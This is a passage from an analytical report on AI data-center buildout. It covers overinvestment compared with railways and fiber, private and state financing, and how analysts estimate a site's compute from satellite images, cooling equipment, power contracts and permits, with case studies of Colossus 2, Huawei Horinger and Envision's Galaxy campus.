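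An optimistic but ordinary investor could approve the current spending, though a pessimist could reasonably expect large losses. The gap between spending and revenue is currently too uncertain to be evidence that the builders have a goal other than selling to customers.

### People have overbuilt railways and fiber too

Even a clear shortfall would be ambiguous, because investors have often built too much of a useful general-purpose network. In 1846, the British Parliament authorized about 9,500 miles of railway, roughly a third of which was never built. Railway investment peaked the following year at about 7 percent of national income, five times the share that Epoch AI gives for American computing infrastructure. By 1850, railway shares had lost more than half their value, although passenger numbers kept rising. Investors had correctly expected railways to spread but had overestimated the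 profits.

Telecommunications companies repeated the mistake with fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year, when it was roughly doubling each year. By 2001, less than 5 percent of American long-distance fiber was in use, according to widely reported estimates. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Broadband and online video later used much of the surplus cable.

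Companies can build a surplus even when they forecast total demand correctly. Suppose five companies correctly predict a market's size and each builds enough to serve 30 percent of it. Together they have built for 150 percent of demand, and at least some of them will lose money. The big technology companies face a similar temptation to overbuild. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes investors who worry both that the companies will overspend and that they will fall behind by spending too little.

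AI data centers differ from the unused fiber-optic cables of 2001 in two ways. Companies are still short of chips and power, so there is no general surplus yet. AI chips also lose their value within a few years, while fiber can last for decades, so a surplus of chips would leave much less for later users. Builders who understand this have a stronger reason to wait for customers, so ordinary optimism would be a somewhat less plausible explanation for a large surplus of chips than for a surplus of fiber. But railway and fiber investors also kept building despite good reasons for caution.

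### What private investors are buying

Investors with different beliefs can finance the same data center. A bondholder receives only interest and repayment, however powerful the borrower's AI becomes, and so has little reason to fund a race that customers will never pay for. A shareholder would profit from a monopoly and may invest for even a small chance of one. The large companies now raise money from both. FactSet (2026) describes a shift toward debt, share sales and leasing, and Murugaboopathy reports that Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. But lending to Amazon is weak evidence about AI, because its other businesses could repay much of the debt.

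Shareholders seem to care about ordinary returns. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent after its October results, which 王 describes as their largest one-day fall since the company went public. Alphabet still expects to increase its spending significantly in 2027. Its managers may have better information than the shareholders or be more afraid of losing to a rival.

The money Anthropic raised is just as hard to interpret. In November it sold shares at $83 each, above its original price range, and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) quotes the company's prediction that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or industrialization did. An investor who believed this could buy the shares because AI is a general-purpose technology, without also believing it is a decisive weapon.

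But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter writer's close reading of the same prospectus, concludes that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI. He reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This plan is close to the intelligence recursion that the case for a lasting lead depends on. People who bought shares may have agreed with either argument or with neither.

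Some private money comes from companies that sell to the businesses they fund. Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft are among the partners putting another $26 billion into Anthropic, which buys computing equipment and services from their industry. Investors like these can earn back their money through extra sales, so their investment is weaker evidence of final demand than a pension fund's.

### When a state pays

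A state can accept losses to gain power, so government money might be more revealing than private money, but that depends heavily on what the state gets in return. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the data-center project that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought a stake in Anthropic the same year.

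These Gulf states have ordinary reasons to invest, since they want good relations with AI suppliers and income that does not depend on oil. A minority stake gives them no control over the models. If AI were about to give its owner a decisive advantage, Washington would be unlikely to let a foreign shareholder benefit from it. The investments therefore fit the general-purpose view slightly better, although a small state that cannot build frontier models might buy a stake under either view.

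The US government has supported the buildout while mostly leaving private companies to pay for it. Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but private investors were to supply the money. A 2025 tax law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, from AI servers to tractors.

Known military purchases of AI are tiny compared with commercial spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together come to about 0.1 percent of the capital expenditure that the four largest technology companies plan for 2026. Classified budgets could contain more, but secret spending on the scale of the visible buildout would be hard to keep out of suppliers' accounts.

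In China, local governments have helped pay for data centers with subsidies, cheap land and cheap electricity. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that companies and officials had announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese outlets' reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused.

After the property market slumped, local officials needed another source of growth, and AI infrastructure had the central government's approval. Some developers had never run a data center and hoped to profit from subsidies. They often built where land and power were cheap, far from the users who needed fast responses. These reasons for building had little to do with AI capability. Journalists' 80 percent estimate is an upper figure, and the growth in AI use since early 2025 may have filled some of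 these sites. Still, a foreign analyst who counted only buildings and public money in 2024 could easily have mistaken a local growth policy for a national race toward decisive AI.

A government that thought a decisive system was close would try not to leave scarce chips idle. It would move them to its best laboratory or order that laboratory to use them where they were. Idle chips are therefore mild evidence against a centrally directed race, even if the state paid for them. Central control over how chips are used would be stronger evidence of such a race than a subsidy.

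### How far the odds move

We can use rough, invented numbers to estimate how strongly overspending points to the weapon-like regime. Suppose builders who expect a decisive weapon have a 40 percent chance of spending far beyond any commercial return, and builders who expect a general-purpose technology have a 30 percent chance of doing so by mistake, as the railway and fiber companies did. If builders always know which regime they are in, overspending is 1.33 times as likely in the weapon-like regime, and seeing it should raise an observer's probability of that regime from 20 percent to 25 percent. If builders are right only 60 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.06 and the probability rises only to 21 percent. The spending of 2026 is even weaker evidence, because customers may yet pay for it.

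There is a better case for watching who pays than how much is spent, because private investors will not cover large losses forever. Suppose private lenders withdraw and a national government takes over the bills, keeps the chips busy and serves no outside customers. The chance of this might be 10 percent if the government believes AI is a decisive weapon and 2 percent if it does not, since a government without that belief could still be rescuing an important industry or building for ordinary military use.

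If the government were perfectly informed, the ratio would be 5 and the estimate would rise from 20 to 56 percent. The estimate would rise to 45 percent if the government were right 90 percent of the time, and to only 25 percent if it were right 60 percent of the time. Nobody has reported such a takeover in the United States, and the subsidies for China's idle data centers don't qualify as one. To recognize a takeover, an observer would need to know what the chips were doing as well as who had paid for them.

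## How much can satellite images reveal about a data center?

Satellite images can show how large a data center is, how quickly it is growing and whether its machinery is running, but not who paid for it or what its chips are computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts estimate compute from a photograph. They find a site, count the machines that cool it, and calculate how much electricity that cooling could support and how many chips that electricity could run.

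### Finding the site

Analysts usually know a data center exists before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI usually hears of one from a company announcement, a news story, a commercial database or a social media post. It learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Its analysts knew only the county, so they searched images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because the design matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. Analysts occasionally find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

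From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, with a flat, pale roof. Analysts identify one by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to go outside, where it appears as rows of boxes with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, are plain rectangles lined up along the building. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables, though Chinese operators often put a building over it. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

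Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters across, which is detailed enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was finished. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count cooling fans. A recent commercial image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so a newspaper or a small research group can afford to check somebody else's claim about a site.

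### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so a building's cooling equipment is a rough guide to how much computing it can support. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. For a given type of equipment, the model predicts how much heat one unit can remove from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. The analysts then use two formulas:

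*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Unless they have better evidence, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

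A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. Seven cooling towers stand beside it, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

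*144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW*

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but this confirms only that the model can estimate cooling capacity from the fans. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives an IT power of 79 MW per building. An analyst who relied on the towers alone would have divided 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.2 and estimated about 175 MW, more than twice as much. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their rated capacity.

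### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company reveals how many chips it has installed. Analysts can then calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14*

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The number of chips also gives the compute, with 1.979 × 10¹⁵ as the peak performance of an H100:

*H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)*

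SpaceX, whose AI division owns the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, disclosed in its stock-market filing that the first group of computers there had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers. Multiplying it by 1.14 gives an IT power of 239 MW. Each processor performs about two and a half times as well as an H100, so the group is equivalent to 278,000 H100s.

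Most owners disclose much less, so analysts usually have to estimate the number of chips from the IT power:

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)*

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in each server. The IT overhead is the 1.14 given earlier. To use the formula, analysts must also know which chip is inside, and they can't identify it from a photograph of the roof. Epoch AI infers the chip from estimates of what each company owned when the building opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

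### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

The Chinese company Huawei announced its Horinger campus, but outsiders have had to work out its size largely from images. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. By February 2025, Building 1 in the West Zone was structurally complete, and Building 4 in the South Zone lacked only some cooling towers.

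A finished building can stand empty, so the analysts looked for signs that the cooling towers were working. A June 2025 image showed colored smears on some of Building 1's fans. Many satellites record different colors of light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. The analysts concluded that Building 1 was running, 20 months after workers began clearing the land. They estimated its IT power at 42 MW and its compute at 19,000 H100e.

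In March 2026, water vapor above some of Building 1's towers suggested that they were still operating. Building 4 had its towers by then, but they showed no vapor and a crane still stood over the building, so the analysts didn't count it yet. By May its fans had colored smears too, and cars were parked out front. Building 5 was running by August, which brought the campus to an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100e.

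Moving fans are good evidence that a building has started up, but they don't show how many of its racks are full. Epoch AI allows for empty racks by multiplying the buildings' chip capacity by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the wider Horinger New Area. If every rack were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e.

According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the analysts estimate that the campus has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Its four densely cooled buildings, one of them not yet running, have a combined capacity of 286 MW. The analysts compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are reasonably close, although owners can install more or less backup power than they need.

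### Horinger and Colossus 2

Construction in Memphis went much faster. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. By September, images showed 121 chillers, enough to support 200 MW. The first group of computers was running in October, and by June 2026 the site had reached 946 MW.

The table compares the two sites. The chip count for Colossus 2 adds up the groups of processors in SpaceX's filing.

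| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since land clearing began | 34 months | under 16 months | |
| AI chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 26% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |

Horinger has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its compute, because Nvidia's newest chips perform far more operations per watt than Huawei's. With Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, Horinger would have the equivalent of about 200,000 H100 chips, two and a half times its estimated compute.

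The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't support conclusions about two countries. Horinger isn't the largest AI data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in the region has 221 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 123,000 H100 chips.

The compute and power of the largest data center have also grown quickly. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. In September it put the doubling time for the largest IT power at a single site at ten months, or growth of about 2.3 times a year. Compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using an older dataset, found that compute doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the performance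 of each chip both growing by about 1.6 times a year.

Sites owned by at least four companies (Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Microsoft) have held the compute record at different times since August 2024. On this measure, no builder has pulled away from the others. We would expect this if AI is a general-purpose technology, but it would also fit the early stages of a close race.

### Checking what companies announce

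Companies like to announce progress early, so a government that relied on press releases could react to a data center that didn't exist yet. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman and would open it by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images, which confirmed that it had broken ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also moved its target for the first phase to December 2026.

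In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The later timeline for the site, which lists 239 MW of IT power in January and 490 MW in April, is consistent with that report.

Images can also be more up to date than official records. In May 2026 Cleanview counted 59 gas turbines at the Mississippi site that powers Musk's data centers, where the state regulator had confirmed 46.

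Independent analysts can also be too optimistic. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. Assuming the usual overhead of 1.4, it would have had about 690 MW in April and 1,320 MW in June, so it was probably at least two months late. Images show what workers have already built, but any projected opening date depends on assumptions about how fast they will build the rest.

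### How wrong can the estimates be?

Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger's estimated 170 MW, that gives a range of about 121 to 238 MW. In the two cases where analysts learned a site's true cooling capacity, the cooling model was almost exactly right. In other cases, they compared the model's results with other estimates, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those estimates. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the analysts had used the same reference data to tune it.

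An error of this size doesn't matter much when one site is far ahead. If Colossus 2's power were overestimated by a factor of 1.4 and Horinger's underestimated by the same factor, Colossus 2 would still have nearly three times as much. The error matters far more when sites are close. New Carlisle ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but it leads Colossus 2 by only about 10 percent, so its rank is uncertain. The record for power doubles every ten months, so a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, and estimates based on images of cooling equipment could easily miss a lead that short.

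Combining several kinds of evidence makes the estimates more reliable. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, some from direct reports and some from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. Evaporative towers remove heat by evaporating water, so they provide much more cooling per fan. In June 2026 Epoch AI put the whole site's capacity at about 450,000 H100e, which would need roughly 370 MW if the site gets as much compute per watt as Microsoft's similar site in Atlanta. The first figure was probably about four times too high. The analysts noticed the error because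 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed one that only doubled a believable figure.

Published estimates can also change substantially within months. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus campus as the largest site by compute, with about 760,000 H100e. By November, Prometheus was no longer among Epoch AI's five largest sites, although the fifth had only 637,000, so Epoch AI had presumably cut its estimate. Between June and September 2026, it also raised its estimate of the compute at Google's Omaha site in November 2024 from 65,000 to 88,000 H100e.

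Other AI data centers aren't in the database. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute as of November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. It gets this figure by comparing the compute at the sites it tracks with an estimate based on global chip sales. The database mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, and data centers below 100 MW are harder to find, so the missing compute isn't necessarily secret. But because the database may cover less than half of the world's AI compute, finding nothing alarming in it is weak evidence that there is nothing alarming elsewhere.

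### Is it an AI data center?

Some researchers doubt that outsiders can find AI data centers from above. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI. They think secret data centers may be difficult to detect. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a country might not need a conspicuous campus. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips, whose supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor.

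According to the Federation of American Scientists, two other researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, raised similar doubts in late 2024, arguing that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from images. The federation is more optimistic about checking known sites, but agrees that analysts may be unable to find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

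Analysts can sometimes use cooling to tell which parts of a campus are for AI. A rack of AI chips gives off far more heat than a rack of ordinary servers, so a data center without much cooling is unlikely to hold many AI chips. At Horinger, workers began clearing the North, West and South Zones at the same time, and an analyst who measured only the size of the campus would have counted all three as AI capacity. But only the West and South Zones later had enough cooling for AI work, so Epoch AI leaves the North Zone out of its compute estimate.

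Amazon's standard data center is an exception to this rule. It has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. The cooling model doesn't work for these buildings. The analysts expect the design to become less practical as chips run hotter, which would make AI data centers easier to recognize over time.

Huawei announced its Horinger campus, and officials held a ceremony there. Satellite images helped analysts work out which parts of this known site were for AI, which is much easier than finding a site that nobody has mentioned. The success at Horinger therefore doesn't refute Scher and Thiergart, who worry about a well-resourced state that is trying to hide its data centers.

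### What heat adds

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, while thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Thermal cameras can therefore work at night, and they could show that equipment is running even when its fans are too small to see. Epoch AI uses some thermal images from drones to determine when data centers start operating, but a drone has to fly close to its target, which is rarely possible at a rival country's data center.

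Satellites would avoid this problem. SatVu, a British company, launched the thermal satellite HotSat-2 in March 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 meters would probably be enough to show useful details of buildings and equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says customers will often see a data center start up days or weeks before its owner announces it, and will be able to tell which parts of a substation are carrying a load.

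These are a seller's claims, published two months before the launch, and at least one is too strong. SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. It would also be hard to convert temperature into megawatts. An evaporative cooling tower, for instance, releases much of its heat by evaporating water, so its surface could be fairly cool while the data center's computers were under heavy load.

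Even without exact measurements, repeated thermal images could help distinguish a data center's capacity from its use. Cooling fans and towers show how much computing a building could support, but not whether anything is running, which heat can reveal. A campus that stayed cool for months after completion would probably be idle, as many of China's new data centers reportedly were around the end of 2024.

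Heat is much less helpful for identifying what kind of work a data center does. SatVu illustrates its service with a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin mining machines also use a lot of electricity and need a lot of cooling, but they don't run AI.

### Who is using it?

Even a perfect estimate of a site's compute would not show who uses it. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks this as speculative. It says ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips at Bayin Ulanqab.

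A data center's users can also change without any construction. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take over all the compute at Musk's first data center in Memphis. A competitor of the company that built it would now be using one of the largest AI data centers in the world, and an analyst might have seen no sign of the change in satellite images from before and after the agreement.

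## How early do power contracts and permits give warning?

Satellite images can't reveal a data center until workers start clearing the land. By then the owner has usually bought the site, asked for electricity and applied for permits. Analysts who can read these records may learn of a project months or years before work begins, though the owner may never build what the records describe.

### From land deal to first operation

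A large American data center project usually starts when a developer buys land, or an option to buy it, often through a little-known company. The developer asks the local utility for a grid connection, and the utility studies which new lines and equipment the connection would need. If they agree on terms, they sign a power contract. The developer also needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators or gas turbines. Workers then clear the land, build a substation and the data halls, and install the cooling equipment and computers. Developers often do several of these steps at once, and some clear land before they have a power contract.

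The first public record of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana appeared more than three years before the campus's first phase is forecast to open. In October 2024 the utility Entergy asked state regulators to let it build three gas power plants, with about 2.26 GW of capacity, to serve a single customer. Meta announced the campus in December. Epoch AI later forecast that the first phase would open in January 2028.

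Air-quality permits are often the most detailed records. Epoch AI uses them to learn how many backup generators a site will have and how powerful they are. The applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Many American local governments post these documents online, but practice varies by locality and even more by country.

| Step | United States | Gulf states | China |
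|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | County deeds, sometimes in a shell company's name | Mostly company announcements | Some local-government notices |
| Grid request | Totals, usually without names | Rarely public | Rarely public |
| Power contract | Partly public if a regulator must approve it | Some announcements by power companies | Mostly company announcements |
| Air-quality or energy permit | Often online | Rarely public | Some approvals online |
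| Clearing, substation and roof | Satellite images | Satellite images | Satellite images |

In the Gulf, outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to announce. Some state-backed power companies, such as TAQA in Abu Dhabi and ACWA Power in Saudi Arabia, are listed on local stock exchanges and disclose major contracts. But a contract for a new power plant may not identify the data centers that will use its electricity.

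Chinese local governments publish some approvals, and reporters have used those from Xinjiang to find projects there. But foreigners can't always open the relevant websites. For this reason, *Design Studio*, a student project that mapped data centers in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, had to combine policy documents with satellite images.

### How much notice does each step give?

A developer can request a grid connection years before a data center opens, because connecting the site often takes longer than building it. Electrical Contractor, an American trade magazine, reports that connecting a data center took 12–18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more. Most manufacturers take two to four years just to deliver large power transformers.

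Construction is much faster. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. The table gives the time from the start of land clearing to first operation at several sites. For Galaxy, a campus in the Chinese city of Ulanqab, the time runs from a July 2025 satellite image that still showed farmland.

| Site | Time to first operation |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 8 months |
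| VNET campus, Ulanqab, buildings 1–5 | about 12 months each |
| Galaxy, Ulanqab | 13 to 15 months |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | about 20 months |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab, buildings 6–9 | about 24 months each (projected) |

Epoch AI's VNET figures show that lead times can double on a single campus. Workers cleared the land for buildings 6 to 9 in late 2024 but hadn't finished the structures by mid-2026.

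A campus takes longer to reach its full size. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total facility power, although some of the dates it used were forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which actually took 14 to 16 months.

Part of a lead time can also be assumed rather than observed. Without direct signs that a building is running, Epoch AI assumes that it starts 150 days after the roof is finished, if the cooling and power equipment is in place. Free, low-resolution satellite images are available only about every three days, and cloud can hide the site. The resulting errors are usually small compared with a lead time of a year or more, but they matter for a site that opens in eight months.

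Eight months is enough time to make a diplomatic protest or prepare an attack, but probably not enough to build a matching data center. If a rival saw the clearing at Colossus 2 on the first day, began its own site immediately and built as fast as Huawei did at Horinger, its site would open a year after Colossus 2, even if land and electricity were ready. To keep up, the rival would have to act on the earlier records, which are less reliable.

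### Why requests exceed construction

By August 2026, large electricity users had asked to connect about 474 GW of new demand to the Texas grid, most of it for data centers. Demand on the whole grid peaked at 85.5 GW in August 2023, a record at the time. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so 474 GW of AI data centers would cost about $14 trillion. That is nearly 20 times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on all their buildings and equipment in 2026.

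Developers will never build most of this requested capacity, and asking for power is cheap. A 2025 Texas law set a minimum fee of $100,000 for studying a large connection, which is trivial for a company planning a $30 billion campus. Developers can also ask for the same power more than once. If a company wants one 1 GW campus and applies to five utilities, their combined records will show 5 GW of demand until the company chooses a site and drops the other four requests. The Texas law therefore requires applicants to disclose any similar request that might lead them to withdraw.

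Some applicants for grid connections have no customer. A landowner with a promised connection can sell the site for more, so it makes sense to apply first and look for a data-center company later. Long queues encourage more speculative applications, because anyone who might need power in 2030 has a reason to join now. Electrical Contractor attributes the longer waits partly to the number of requests, which has overwhelmed grid operators.

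Ohio provides the best evidence of how many requests are speculative. The utility AEP Ohio had about 30 GW of data-center requests when regulators approved new terms in July 2025. Large data centers would have to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they had requested, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Once developers faced this commitment, requests fell by more than half, to about 13 GW. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects that couldn't bear the cost.

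Even completed data centers tend to use less power than their owners requested. In its 2025 forecast, the Texas grid operator ERCOT cut the figures for future data centers roughly in half because existing ones had used only about half the power requested.

Projects with a promised opening date are only somewhat more reliable than grid requests. SynMax, which sells construction data, counted nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, that were supposed to open in 2026. It now expects about 200 of them to open, totaling around 10 GW. The research firm Sightline Climate separately found that developers were building only about 5 GW of the 16 GW due in 2026, according to Archdesk, a construction software company.

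Both counts suggest that about a third of promised capacity appears on time. A third of the Texas requests would be 158 GW, almost twice the 2023 peak demand. That estimate is probably much too high, because many of the Texas applicants haven't yet promised an opening date.

Early plans can also understate how large a project will become. Meta announced Hyperion in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. According to Al Jazeera, specialist publications reported that the company bought about 1,400 acres of adjoining land in late 2025, and in July 2026 Meta raised the plan to 5 GW and more than $50 billion. An analyst who took Entergy's 2.26 GW application as Hyperion's final size would have underestimated the current plan by more than half.

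Delays are easy to mistake for cancellations. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was supposed to reach 1.2 GW. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reported, citing unnamed sources, that nearly two years into the project only two buildings were in use, with about 103 MW of IT power each, and a third was finished but almost empty. But by late 2026, Epoch AI listed 824 MW at Abilene, which matches eight buildings of that size and, with cooling and other overheads, is close to the planned 1.2 GW.

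### Generating power on site

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid can generate their own electricity. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes American companies turning to on-site gas turbines for this reason. This makes grid records less useful. If a campus runs 400 MW of its own turbines and takes 100 MW from the utility, an analyst who looks only at the grid connection will miss four-fifths of its power.

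Gas turbines pollute the air, so they need permits too, and these can reveal power supplies that the grid records leave out. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but many of its turbines are across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI, quoted by TechSpot, suggests the company may have put them there to get faster approval. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's records would have badly underestimated the site's power supply.

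A permit can also come too late to give warning. Environmental groups reported in spring 2025 that Musk's company was running more than 30 turbines at its first Memphis data center without a permit. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July.

Equipment orders may appear earlier. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic, a company that develops passenger jets, announced that Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, had ordered 29 Boom gas turbines with a total capacity of 1.21 GW. An order like this is more reliable than a grid request because the buyer has committed money. But it doesn't necessarily show where the turbines will go, and a developer can move them to another site.

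Batteries leave fewer official records because they produce no exhaust and so don't need an air-quality permit. They are still visible from above, and Epoch AI's researchers saw finished battery facilities and connected turbines near Colossus 2. Most large sites also connect to the grid eventually, so a utility may receive a connection request even when the data center opens on its own power.

### The Galaxy campus at Ulanqab

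*China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes developers approaching farmers in one village in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, for land about two years ago. One farmer gave up roughly half of his fields for more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). A journalist there could have heard about the data centers then, but a foreign analyst might have found no public record of those conversations.

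Lebanon24 reports on an investigation of the Galaxy campus by Al Jazeera's open-source unit. In July 2025, satellite images showed farmland and a small village on the site. About 15 months later, in late October 2026, the owner delivered a first phase of around 200 MW to customers. The second phase should open in the second quarter of 2027.

The owner is Envision, a Chinese company that makes wind turbines and batteries. On August 6, Envision (2026) announced that it had commissioned the campus, which it designed to grow to more than 2 GW. The main building should eventually hold up to a million AI chips and deliver a million petaflops, or 10²¹ operations per second. If that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, the building would have about 505,000 H100e, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now. Envision didn't give the capacity of the first phase.

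Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), who visited in September, reported smaller numbers in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*. They put the first phase at 120 MW, delivered in August after less than a year of construction, and the whole campus at up to 800 MW of IT power. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* also gives 120 MW. The higher figure from October might include cooling and part of the second phase. Overheads wouldn't account for the gap between 800 MW and the planned 2 GW, but Envision may be counting later extensions.

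Even the smaller plan, for 800 MW, is ambitious. Envision delivered 120 MW in its first year and expects to finish the campus by the end of 2027. That leaves about 16 months to add the other 680 MW, which would mean building roughly four times as fast as before. This may be possible, because work on the rest of the campus has already started and Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers in the surrounding zone. But an analyst should treat the 800 MW as a target.

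Galaxy's power supply is also easy to misread. Envision has built two wind farms, about 80 kilometers apart, with a combined capacity of 420 MW. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den 800 MW'lık dev yapay zeka veri merkezi hamlesi*, a Turkish report, they should provide more than 60 percent of the electricity for the first two phases, which will need about 240 MW. These figures are consistent if the turbines average about a third of their maximum output, which is normal for a good wind site. Treating the wind farms' capacity as the data center's power demand would overestimate the first two phases by 75 percent.

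Gerke writes in *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* that the Ulanqab data centers will have their own power lines and be largely independent of the public grid. At Galaxy, up to 40 percent of the electricity for the first phases would have to come from elsewhere. Chinese grid companies may therefore know a good deal about the campus, but outsiders would probably learn more by looking for the wind farms and the power lines connecting them to the campus.

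### Judging the warning

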